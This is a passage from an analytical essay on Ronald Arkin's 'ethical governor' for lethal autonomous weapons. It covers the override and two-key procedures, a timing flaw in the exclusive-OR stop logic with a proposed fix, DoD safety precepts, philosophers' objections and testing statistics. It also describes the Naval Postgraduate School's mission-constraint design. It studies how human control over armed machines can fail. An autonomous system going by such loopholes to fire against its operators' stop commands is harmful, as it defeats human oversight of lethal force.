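Releasing a blocked attack is deliberately slow. The interface lists each prohibition the attack would break, explains why, and shows any relevant expert opinion. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the text of the law. The operator must tick off each violation separately. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then each send a coded authorisation. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authority, the military's lawyers and "International Authorities", though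 the designers name no particular body. If the attack would still break a rule when the operator is about to fire, the system shows a final warning before the operator can pull the trigger.

The notice can deter an unlawful attack but probably can't prevent one, because it is sent after the system has accepted the override. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a later review by lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements".

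This asymmetry makes sense for a drone that hunts convoys and tanks. If an operator stops a lawful attack by mistake, the target may get away, but someone can often try again. People may die if two officers wrongly release a blocked attack.

A positive override also changes who is responsible. In the designers' view, it turns the machine from an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, so the people who gave the command must accept all responsibility for what follows. Respondents in Arkin's opinion survey similarly held the soldier most responsible for lethal errors by a robot under the soldier's direct control, and they blamed the robot's designer 31% less for those errors than for an autonomous robot's. But assigning all responsibility to the people who gave the command seems too strong. If two officers release an attack near a cemetery and the drone has mistaken mourners for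 soldiers, the officers are at fault for overriding the rule on cemeteries, but they did not cause the misidentification.

### Whether anyone should be able to release a blocked attack

The case for a positive override comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which distinguishes four attitudes to the laws of war. Some people ignore the laws whenever breaking them seems useful. Others gradually relax them, discounting the enemy's rights because their own cause feels urgent. A third group obeys them whatever the consequences, and a fourth overrides them only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe".

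Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey the laws whatever the consequences, while possibly leaving humans the power to override them in a catastrophe. They stress Walzer's point that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so a soldier or statesman who overrides them must accept the guilt. The warnings and signatures are meant to make that burden plain to the people who take it on.

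However, the procedure requires only that two authorised people agree and have seen the warnings. It doesn't test whether a catastrophe is imminent, and a single drone strike will rarely decide whether one happens. An operator and their immediate superior might well agree to bomb a funeral because a wanted commander is among the mourners, a decision much closer to the first of Walzer's attitudes than to the last.

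The designers generally advise against overriding a prohibition during a mission, and write of this positive override that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". They argue that without it, the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That is true only of the operator's errors, since the governor can still wrongly permit an attack by itself.

The better argument for keeping a positive override is that the governor will sometimes block lawful attacks. Its map may show a hospital that closed years ago, or no order may require the attack, as with the lone supply truck. Staff can correct the map, and a commander can add an obligation for supply trucks. These remedies are safer than an override, but they take longer, and sometimes the truck will escape. That seems acceptable for a drone on the attack, because removing the override means two people can no longer set the law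 aside.

### When a stop command permits fire

The exclusive OR also has a timing problem. The designers give no timed example, so this one is invented. A drone has permission to attack a truck, which then pulls up outside a hospital. The operator sees the hospital and presses stop, but the signal takes 0.4 seconds to reach the drone. Before it arrives, the governor finds the hospital on its map and withdraws permission.

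| Time | Event | Governor's setting | Override | Final flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The governor permits the attack | True | False | True |
| 1.8 s | The operator presses stop | True | False | True |
| 2.0 s | The governor withdraws permission | False | False | False |
| 2.2 s | The stop command reaches the drone | False | True | True |

At 2.2 seconds, the drone may fire again. The governor denies permission and the operator has set the override to stop the attack, but the exclusive OR of these two inputs permits firing.

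A faster radio link would not solve this. If the stop command arrives at 1.9 seconds, before the governor reacts, and stays in force until someone clears it, the flag correctly goes to false. A tenth of a second later, the governor withdraws its own permission, and the flag returns to true. The operator's stop therefore works only while the governor permits firing.

The two-key check would catch the error if the software enforced it properly. When the late command arrives, the governor's setting is false, so reversing it counts as a release and needs a second person. No second authorisation has arrived, so the software should reject the command and leave the flag false. The drone must check the governor's setting when the command takes effect, because when the operator pressed the button the setting was still true and one person was enough. If the stop arrived first, the software must also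 repeat the check whenever the governor changes its setting, even though nobody has sent a new command.

Requiring two people to authorise a release can still fail. Suppose the operator and their superior both see the hospital and press the override to stop the attack. If the governor withdraws permission first, the drone receives two valid messages from two authorised people, which is what it requires for a release. The tick boxes for each broken rule would probably prevent this, because neither person has ticked any, but it would be simpler to use separate signals for stopping an attack and releasing a weapon.

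A safer rule gives "stop" its own signal and lets it win every time:

final flag = (governor OR both keys) AND NOT stop

"Both keys" is true only if two authorised people have asked for a release. In the hospital example, the governor's setting is false, nobody has turned a key and the stop is true, so the final flag is false whichever command arrives first. The two rules compare as follows:

| What the people want | Governor's setting | Exclusive OR | Stop always wins |
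|---|---|---|---|
| No change | False | Blocked | Blocked |
| Release, with both keys | False | Permitted | Permitted |
| No change | True | Permitted | Permitted |
| Stop | True | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stop | False | Permitted | Blocked |
| Release, with both keys | True | Blocked | Permitted |

The first four rows match the designers' table, so the new rule keeps all the behavior they specified. In the last two rows, the human decision matches the governor's output, but the exclusive OR alone produces the opposite result.

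Under the new rule, a stop should also remain in force until someone deliberately clears it, and each use of the keys should apply to one target, for a short time only. Otherwise, two officers who release an attack on one building could leave the drone free to attack the next one, even if the governor would have blocked that attack.

Arkin and colleagues also describe two methods of override as though they were equivalent, but reversing the flag can have a different effect from removing the particular prohibition that blocks the attack. Suppose two officers release an attack on soldiers in a cemetery, and the soldiers then surrender. If the officers reversed the flag, the governor had already set it to false and keeps it there, so the reversed flag still permits the drone to fire. If they removed only the rule on cultural property, the rule against attacking people who surrender still applies,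 and the governor blocks the attack. The design calls for the system to keep monitoring for violations during an override, so a warning should appear in either case, but only the second method stops the weapon without relying on the operator to read the warning.

### Two messages or two people

The designers adapted their two-key rule from military safety engineering. DSP-15, one of 19 design precepts in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), requires "a minimum of two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence" before a weapon can fire. Each message must result from a separate action by an authorised entity. In practice, one message arms the weapon and the other fires it, so a weapon that has received only the "arm" command may not fire, even if it has already selected a target.

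The stated purpose of DSP-15 is to ensure that no single failure can both arm and fire a weapon. One person can send both the arming and firing messages, and one of the two safeguards need not come from a person. In one of the guide's examples, a satellite-navigation device prevents a drone from arming its weapons outside a chosen area, and the fire command comes from elsewhere. Another example is a Navy system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once a crew has switched it on, the system finds aircraft, decides which are threats and engages them until it has destroyed them, without human input. The guide does not explain which two messages satisfy the precept in that case.

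Arkin and colleagues made the rule stricter in two ways. The messages must come from two different authorised entities, which they elsewhere describe as two separate individuals. Neither message may originate on the weapon's launching platform, whereas DSP-15 only says that they should not both originate there. The navigation device on the drone could therefore supply one of the two messages DSP-15 requires, but neither of those needed for an override. These changes turn a precaution against faulty wiring and accidental actions into a check on one person's judgement.

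The 2007 guide also covers the kind of error in the hospital example. Under DSP-8, which deals with aborting an operation, designers must consider commands that arrive out of sequence and "race conditions", where the result depends on which of two signals arrives first. The guide describes a drone that loses its link just after receiving a command to fire. The drone turns for home, and when contact returns, it is unclear whether the old command still applies. The Department of Defense recommends considering a limit on how long arm and fire commands remain valid, which would prevent an old permission from taking effect again.

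In the current edition of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), DSP-15 is a different precept, on common controls and displays for functions such as manual override. The two-message rule is now one of the detailed considerations under DSP-4, on preventing unintended firing, and "shall" has become "should". The change removes no binding duty, since both editions are guidance, but according to the 2007 edition, the choice between the two words reflected the safety community's level of concern.

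The messages in the 2021 edition come from the "controller entity". The guide defines a control entity as a human or software that a human in command has authorised. On a literal reading, a program at a ground station could send both the arm and the fire message, so the two messages do not show that two people, or even one, considered the attack. Another precept allows software to give this consent only if an operator has set or verified the firing criteria beforehand, and the guide prefers human control of weapon release.

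The Department of Defense is partly stricter than Arkin's design about how an operator can stop the weapon. It says the operator should be able to abort the mission, where appropriate and feasible, through a function separate from the AI software, and that the abort command may need its own communication path. A crashed governor then could not prevent a human from stopping the weapon. The Department also says that approvals for operator-confirmed targets should expire after a time that suits the mission.

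But the guide also gives the example of a kill switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order, so that nobody sets it off by accident. One person can perform both, though it takes longer than pressing a red button. The precaution is reasonable for a switch that might crash a drone or make it destroy itself. If the command only withholds fire, an accidental press usually does much less harm, so there is little reason to slow the operator down. Designers could provide a guarded switch that ends the mission and an unguarded one that holds fire.

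### A test without operators

The prototype covered only the steps before a mission. Arkin and colleagues tested these steps in what they call a feasibility experiment, in which an experimenter played a naive user who logs on and tries to start a mission. The override interface remained a concept, so nobody tested the two keys, the warnings or the exclusive OR on people.

They prepared two missions. One was the cemetery scenario from the governor's demonstration. The advisor correctly told the user that the orders required attacks on the enemy but that a prohibition protected targets near cultural property. The other came from a video known as "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man, and the crew goes on to destroy a truck. For a drone on a similar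 mission, the advisor displayed the relevant law and the user's obligations towards prisoners of war.

In the test, the software retrieved the right rules for two missions and displayed them. The only user was an experimenter playing the operator, so the test could not show how real operators would behave, including whether they would click through the screens in ten seconds. The experimenter was not tired, under orders or worried about soldiers on the ground, and the test included no users working without the advice for comparison.

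The designers knew this, and wrote that further experiments would test whether people who use the advisor follow the laws of war more closely than people who do not. Arkin's September 2009 final report to the Army records that the team "prototyped and demonstrated" the advisor but gives no results from such a comparison.

The helicopter case also raises a difficulty for the two-key rule. The pilot probably knew before take-off that killing a wounded man who no longer poses a threat is illegal, but someone else gave the instruction during the attack. On an armed drone, the governor should block that shot if its sensors recognise that the man is wounded, and the crew would then need a positive override to fire. If the person giving the instruction were the operator's immediate superior, the two people whose agreement the design requires would already agree, and only the warnings and the knowledge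 that lawyers would see the log would remain to deter them.

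## Objections to the ethical governor and the replies

Critics of Arkin's governor mostly accept that it would apply its rules as written. They object to the assumptions behind the rules, starting with the assumption that the machine can correctly identify the people it detects.

### Recognising a civilian

An ethical governor can't enforce a ban on attacking civilians if the weapon can't recognise them. Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it reasons about information that other people's systems would have to supply. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors may detect a human being but reveal little else. The law gives programmers no definition of a civilian that they could code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with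 perfect sensors, a robot would need some understanding of what was happening around it. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it unless its database lists the radar as friendly. The Harpy can't tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a weapon would have to judge what people are doing as well as who they are. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) discusses the Red Cross guidance, which sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, the harm must follow in one causal step, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A camera can show a man firing a rifle at soldiers, but he may be defending his family from their unlawful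 attack and taking no part in hostilities.

Sharkey thinks the governor's vocabulary hides the problem. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. He suggested calling such a routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Sharkey applies this test to the robot's "guilt" variable, which works like a thermostat and could just as well be called a "weapons disabler". If we also rename the statement "target is discriminated" to G0034, the cemetery test shows that the drone holds fire when G0034 is true and a landmark is near, but it doesn't show what makes G0034 true.

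Arkin replies that the governor holds fire whenever sensor certainty is below the threshold, and that sensors will improve. In 2017, Arkin's chapter for UNODA put battlefield use of ethical software "a decade or two away". Sharkey had been much more pessimistic, expecting at most limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. On sensors alone, Arkin's forecast looks better, since Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes battlefield sensors that now have "superhuman resolution".

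But a certainty threshold is only as reliable as the certainty estimate, which depends on what share of the people in front of the sensor are fighters. Suppose a hypothetical classifier correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians.

| Setting | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied town | 100 | 1,900 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
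| Front line | 1,900 | 100 | 1,805 | 5 | 0.3% |

Half of the people the software flags in the town are civilians, compared with about one in 360 of those the same software flags at the front. If engineers measured the certainty at the front and the army then used the weapon in the town, a reading of 0.95 would be badly wrong, and the governor could not detect the error. This is a good reason to limit the weapon to narrow missions, as Arkin insists. In a later exchange, he gives the example of guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, where a sensor should pick up few civilians.

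Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, similarly argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road might be hurt, playing or planting a bomb. Ramos holds that more data and computing power won't fix this, because the task requires judgement. The essay's main evidence is one incident from 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised fire. It went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. The incident is at least as much evidence against human judgement as for it, and Ramos accepts that software flagging contradictions between the reports might have helped. It is also weak evidence of how often a machine would have made the same mistake.

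The perception objection is therefore strongest where fighters live among civilians, and much weaker for a weapon that targets warships or tanks. Some later designs allow for this by relying on limits that a machine can check easily, such as a boundary on a map.

### Weighing deaths against advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well, and the US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In Sharkey's example, 200 children are at a school near the target, and a careful choice of bomb reduces the deaths from 200 to 50. Software can help choose the bomb, but it can't determine whether the target justifies killing 50 children.

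Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so the governor's table of permitted damage can't have been calculated. Someone decided that a target with a necessity score of 3 justifies "medium" damage and a target with a score of 2 does not. The governor then applies that person's decision to attacks they never saw.

One reply is that commanders face the same problem. They already use estimates of collateral damage and have to compare them with something that nobody can measure. A written table also has some advantages over a commander's instinct, because it doesn't become more permissive after a bad day, and lawyers can read it and argue about it before the mission.

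However, a commander decides after considering an estimate, whereas the governor's table itself determines how much damage is allowed. Asaro argues that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake rather than prescribing a calculation, and that the value of a military objective isn't fixed until someone has considered them. Suppose that at dawn a planner gives a bridge a score of 4, which allows medium damage, because enemy tanks are about to cross it. By noon the tanks have crossed and the reason for accepting that damage is gone, but the table still allows it. A commander with the same estimate could notice the change. If the governor's scores expired after an hour, a person who had to renew them could notice it too. But the table would still treat unequal cases alike, because if planners define "medium" as three to ten deaths, any score that allows three deaths also allows ten.

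The table makes more sense as a ceiling than as permission to fire. It would then stop any attack above the limit and leave a person to decide whether an attack below it was worth the harm. In Arkin's design, the table is the last test, and the weapon fires if the attack passes.

### Whose interest the governor serves

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argues that the name "ethical governor" is misleading for a weapon, because the device's purpose clashes with the interests of the people who design and operate a military robot. Watt's governor kept a steam engine at the steady speed its owner wanted, whereas an ethical governor will sometimes let an enemy escape. In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, a German magazine interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias said more bluntly that impartial moral rules would occasionally favour the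 enemy, so the military will install a version that favours itself.

This seems too cynical as a general claim. Armies teach their soldiers the law of war and sometimes punish those who break it, and atrocities can lose them allies and local support. People also fit devices that work against their immediate interests. Haulage firms, for example, fit speed limiters to their lorries, even though faster lorries would deliver sooner. But they do so because the law requires it and inspectors check.

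An ethical governor has no independent inspector. Arkin's design requires two people to authorise a change to the stored laws of war, but both belong to the force that wants to use the weapon. That force can also loosen the governor's restrictions without changing the laws, by lowering the certainty threshold or giving more targets a necessity score of 5. Researchers have also warned that someone could alter an ethical layer to serve the opposite purpose.

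Matthias also objects to who writes the rules. The governor stores the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which the military drafts for each conflict. In the interview, Matthias attributes the rules of engagement to a secret circle of officials with no democratic mandate, whom nobody can identify or call to account afterwards. This is overstated. US air defence rules go to a named commander for approval, and Arkin's design holds whoever writes the rules responsible for their wording. Matthias's objection about the code is stronger. Hardly anyone outside the project would ever read it, and the enemy, who has the greatest interest in its working, certainly wouldn't.

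Matthias wants independent outsiders to build the moral component, with public code and democratic approval. Full publication is probably unrealistic, because an enemy who knew how close to a mosque an army's drones will attack would also know where to shelter from them. Independent inspectors with access to secret material could check the code and the settings without revealing them to the enemy. They would have to see the settings for real missions, because a program that looks harmless can do a great deal of damage with the wrong settings.

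Inspection doesn't address Matthias's other objection, that a governor can't dissent from its rules. A governor corrects departures from a standard someone else set, but conscience sometimes requires a person to reject the standard. Matthias mentions Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not fire on their fellow citizens. Arkin's robot can also refuse an attack, but only if its rules forbid it. A government that planned to shoot protesters would leave out the rule against doing so, and there would be no soldier in the aircraft to refuse. Adding more rules wouldn't help, because the same government writes them.

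### Who can fairly be blamed

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The bombing is not a malfunction, and the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He then looks for a person to hold responsible for the bombing.

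The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could choose wrongly. If it also learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will go astray. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, is supposed to pick its own targets, and the more freely it picks, the less the officer controls the result. Sparrow thinks we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to take the blame.

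In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that robots have no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility, as with other weapons. The responsibility advisor puts this into practice by requiring the operator to accept responsibility before launch.

Arkin's argument is stronger than Sparrow's when applied to the governor's own rules. Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn and form their own aims, but the 2009 governor doesn't learn. Sparrow also concedes that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go wrong. If the governor approved an attack on surrendering soldiers, investigators could look for the missing prohibition or false evidence, and then for the person responsible.

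Even if a governor's rules are readable, the classifier that interprets its sensor data may not be. Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that moral decisions often depend on how we classify something, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep-learning software arrives at a classification. If the classifier mistakes a white flag for a rifle, it is again unclear who is to blame, which is Sparrow's objection.

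The operator's signature doesn't settle who is responsible, because the responsibility advisor gives no error rate. Gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, so it is fair to blame an artillery officer who fires too close to a school. Without a comparable figure, the operator is just the person everyone agreed in advance to blame. Asaro would then look further up the chain for someone responsible, and he argues that designing a system that leaves nobody properly responsible is itself unethical.

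In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) share Sparrow's assumptions about just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons for which such accidents are typical. So a governed weapon whose unexplained errors were very rare might pass Sparrow's test.

Compensating victims is easier than assigning blame. Matthias suggested in the interview that civil law could use a legal fiction to hold a self-driving car liable, as it already does with companies, and have insurance pay for the damage. A state could likewise pay the families of people its weapons killed without first proving anyone's fault. The families would get money, but they would not learn who was responsible and why, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

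### When the rules conflict

Arkin's book reproduces rules of engagement from the Kosovo war, and Matthias found a contradiction in them. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, but another makes enemy aircraft, which Matthias takes to include airliners, legitimate targets over the enemy's own territory.

The governor would spare the airliner if its sensors recognised it, because a single prohibition blocks an attack whatever the obligations require. Holding fire never breaks a rule against attacking, so the governor always has at least one option that its prohibitions allow, but an obligation may go unmet. Suppose a drone is guarding an aid convoy, and gunmen start shooting at it from inside a crowd. The drone's orders require an attack but a prohibition forbids it, so the drone does nothing while people in the convoy die. That may well be the right answer, but the governor always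 ranks the prohibition above the obligation, however large the convoy and however small the crowd. Arkin's UNODA chapter acknowledges that abstract rules often conflict in specific situations and that it is often unclear how to resolve the conflict.

After launch, doing nothing may no longer be safe. If a family walks up to the target while a missile is in flight, an operator may be able to steer the missile away, but it has to come down somewhere. If the only other place within reach is a field with farmers in it, every available action breaks a rule.

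Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, build a series of cases from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one group of people unless someone diverts it towards another. In the first case, no choice is right for a human or a machine. In the next two, a right choice exists but neither a human nor a machine could recognise it, either because it depends on a person's change of heart or because a fact is missing (a villain is pulling a switch that has rusted solid).

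In the last case, a robot must decide whether to detain an engineer of doubtful loyalty who has written the software for a railway switch. She should stay in custody if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and otherwise she should go free. The robot has the entire code and needs no other information. There is a right answer, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might have written.

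The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program A could always do this. We could then write a second program, A′, which takes any program as input and uses A to check whether that program stops when run on its own code. If A returns "yes", A′ loops forever, and if A returns "no", A′ stops. Now consider what happens when A′ runs on its own code. If it stops, A must have returned "yes", which would make A′ loop. If it loops, A must have returned "no", which would make it stop. Both cases are contradictions, so A can't exist. Englert and colleagues extend the result to whether a particular instruction in a program will ever run, which is what the robot has to determine about the switch.

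The paper calls its scenario artificial and does not claim that a human guard would do better, so it gives no reason to prefer a human at the trigger. A weapon also rarely has to judge an arbitrary computer program before firing.

The result matters more to the inspectors Matthias wants, because no general tool can find every hidden instruction in every possible program. But engineers can avoid this difficulty by writing programs simple enough to check. The governor's prohibitions and obligations depend on a limited list of true-or-false statements. With 20 statements there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and an ordinary laptop could test them all. The logical limits are a reason to keep a governor small and to be suspicious of one too complicated to check in full.

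### Killing within the rules

The dignity objection would apply even if a governed weapon never broke a rule. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes several versions of it. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch argues that machines can't understand the value of a human life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

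Asaro gives the fullest argument against letting machines decide to kill. A defendant has a right to a hearing before people who can question the rules as well as apply them, and no level of accuracy would make a machine an acceptable replacement for the court. Asaro thinks killing in war is similar because the law expects a person to consider the lives at stake before taking them. A program that always picked lawful targets would still skip that step.

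Much of ordinary war also seems to involve killing people without considering them individually. Gunners who shell a trench don't consider the soldiers in it one by one. Asaro asks for an informed human decision in each use of force. A barrage can satisfy that because someone decides to fire it, but then a commander who sends a governed drone against one known convoy seems to satisfy it too. The objection gets stronger as the human decision becomes more remote from the deaths. A drone that searches a district for a week, attacking whatever fits its orders, kills people whom nobody had in mind when it took off.

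Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes that human dignity is an ambiguous concept and that other weapons also compromise it, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow admits that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but argues that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. The strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. Arkin would say the robot doesn't, because a machine without moral agency is a weapon that a person uses.

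*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* defends a more modest standard. An attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from noncombatants, doesn't target the latter and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine could meet this standard in principle by acting as a responsible soldier would, and the governor's defenders could be expected to like the standard. But Arkin's 2009 prototype fails it because it keeps incidental harm to an acceptable level instead of minimising it, as the convoy attack showed.

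*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. If that is right, a governor could make matters worse by formally approving each attack. Researchers could at least partly test this claim by comparing how operators talk and decide before and after a year with such a system.

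Most of the disagreement is over whether to use governed weapons if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. If the weapons killed 80 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed 100, Arkin would say that we ought to use them. Asaro would disagree, and would have to accept the 20 additional deaths unless there were another way to avoid them.

### Better than a soldier

Arkin answers nearly all of these objections by arguing that robots should be judged against human soldiers, not against perfection. He calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argues that if robots could obey the law better than soldiers do, we might be morally obliged to use them. Besides lacking fear and anger, he says, a robot might combine information from many sources faster than a person, watch the conduct of everyone on the battlefield and report violations.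 It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The last advantage is doubtful, because a classifier that knows five kinds of aircraft may misclassify a sixth as one of them. The others seem real, but Asaro points out that most of them don't require a machine to make the decision. Operators of remotely piloted aircraft are already out of danger, so they don't need to shoot early to save themselves. Software that recognises civilians better than people do could advise the crew, and a robot could report war crimes without being armed. Sharkey adds that soldiers' failures are no evidence that machines will succeed, and would rather spend the money on better ethical training and monitoring.

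A fair test would therefore compare a governed machine with two crews, one unaided and one that has the same sensors and uses the same software for advice. If the advised crew does best, Arkin's argument supports giving soldiers better tools. The test should also include the machine with its governor switched off, to separate the governor's effect from that of better sensors.

Asaro observed in 2012 that there was no agreed way to measure how well a machine distinguishes civilians or judges proportionality. The army survey that Arkin cites doesn't provide a baseline for human soldiers, because it records what they admitted and believed, not how often they attacked the wrong people. A useful record would cover every occasion when a crew or machine could have fired, whether or not it did. Otherwise a machine could look safe by rarely attacking anything. Investigators would have to establish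 afterwards who the people were, without relying on the weapon's own sensors.

Showing that a machine makes fewer targeting errors than human crews would take many engagements. If crews attack the wrong target once in 100 engagements, the machine would need about 300 without a mistake for us to be 95% confident that its error rate was lower (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). If crews err once in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. If the machine's error rate were 1% and the crews' 2%, a comparison would need roughly 2,300 engagements by each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. These calculations assume that each engagement is an independent trial. But copies of one program share their faults, so 300 attacks without error on tanks in a desert are weak evidence of how the program will perform in a wood.

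Testers should collect such data without letting the machine fire. They can run the governor silently alongside human crews, record what it would have done and compare this with what investigators later find. Crew and machine would then face the same scenes. The main weakness is that the enemy wouldn't be trying to fool the machine yet. Fighters who learn that a governor spares anyone near a landmark, or anyone with raised hands, will use that knowledge, and the earlier error rate will no longer apply.

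Even if an ethical governor reduces civilian harm per attack, it might not reduce civilian deaths overall. If a governed weapon harms half as many civilians per attack, but its users attack three times as often because it is cheap and safe for them, total harm rises by half. Arkin supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, but a standard that counted only errors per attack would not account for the increase in attacks.

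## Limits written into the mission before launch

Arkin's governor has to evaluate each attack as it arises. In other designs, people settle most of the permissions before launch, which leaves fewer decisions to the machine. The most detailed of these designs comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, where Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Robert McGhee and Duane Davis write a robot's orders as a short series of goals and decide in advance what follows if each one succeeds or fails. Software then checks the orders for gaps and contradictions. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, describes the method.

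The method assumes that a commander can take responsibility for a robot only if the commander understands what it will do, so people and machines must be able to read the same orders. As a test, Brutzman and colleagues suggest that an officer who reads the orders should be able to say that the crew understands the mission and could carry it out without the robot.

### A robot organised like a submarine crew

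The school's first robot submarine, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s. It was six feet long and weighed about 600 pounds. Its software followed the Rational Behavior Model, which has three levels based on how navies run crewed submarines. The strategic level, like the commanding officer, chooses the next goal. The tactical level, like the officers on watch, works out how to achieve it, for instance by planning a search pattern. The execution level, like the junior crew, moves the control surfaces and reads the sensors.

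On Phoenix, the strategic level worked out what to do from general rules and facts. It performed well at sea, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove that such a program would carry out a given mission correctly. For Aries, a larger successor, they used a fixed set of steps and specified what came after each, and so were able to check every possible outcome. Neither vehicle's software had ethical limits. The team turned to those in the early 2010s, when it began considering experiments with larger and more powerful robots.

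Until then, a goal could end only in success or failure. The team added a third outcome, "exception", for when a vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. Suppose a drone is ordered to search an area for a lifeboat and stay out of neutral waters. Finding the boat is a success, and searching the whole area without finding it is a failure. If a current starts to carry the drone over the boundary, that is an exception, and the drone moves to the step the planners chose for that case. A mission with five goals and no loops has at most 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences of outcomes, few enough for a person to check by hand.

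This check covers only the strategic level. In the team's interactive tests, a person plays the robot and answers "success", "failure" or "exception" to each goal. The tests can show that a drone will ask for instructions when a search fails, but not that it will notice the failure. The tactical level, where the drone searches and identifies, contains loops that nobody can test in full. The team therefore puts a time limit on each tactical process and counts any overrun as a failure.

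### What the software checks

An ontology, in computing, is a vocabulary with rules that software can reason about. The team's Mission Execution Ontology defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle" and says how they fit together. A mission must start with exactly one goal, for example, and every other goal must be reachable from it. The most useful rule concerns the match between a mission and the vehicle that will carry it out:

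a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can achieve every goal and recognise every constraint

If a drone's orders require it to keep 1,000 metres away from other vessels, but its sensors can't detect a vessel at that distance, the software rejects the mission while the drone is still on deck.

However, the software does not verify the list of the vehicle's abilities. If an engineer records that a drone can tell a pirate boat from a fishing boat, the mission passes whether or not that is true. Sharkey's complaint about the governor's statement "target is discriminated" applies here as well. The ontology can show that the orders are complete and consistent, but someone still has to measure how well the drone can distinguish targets.

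### Pirates and a merchant ship

In one of the team's four example missions, an armed drone defends a merchant ship against pirates in small boats, far from the warship that launched it. The table summarizes the steps set out in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019).

| Stage | What the drone does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Finds the merchant ship, follows it from beyond the range of small arms and sends regular reports | Whether to change its orders |
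| Confirm | Checks its constraints and the defensive responses open to it | What authority it has |
| Classify | Photographs all the vessels nearby and labels each one friend, foe, neutral or unknown | Whether the labels are right |
| Warn | Alerts the merchant crew, then warns the pirates by radio, loudspeaker, siren, light and smoke | Whether to start, since a warning may provoke an attack |
| Watch | Stays close and reports whether the pirates retreat or attack | Whether to escalate, perhaps with a warning shot |
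| Attack | Fires on the boats that most threaten the ship | Whether to authorise lethal force, and whether to go on |

A person must confirm the labels before anyone can authorise lethal force, and the drone needs that authority even to fire a warning shot. The drone has to come within range of the pirates' guns to take its photographs, so the mission plan allows some risk to the drone in return for better identification.

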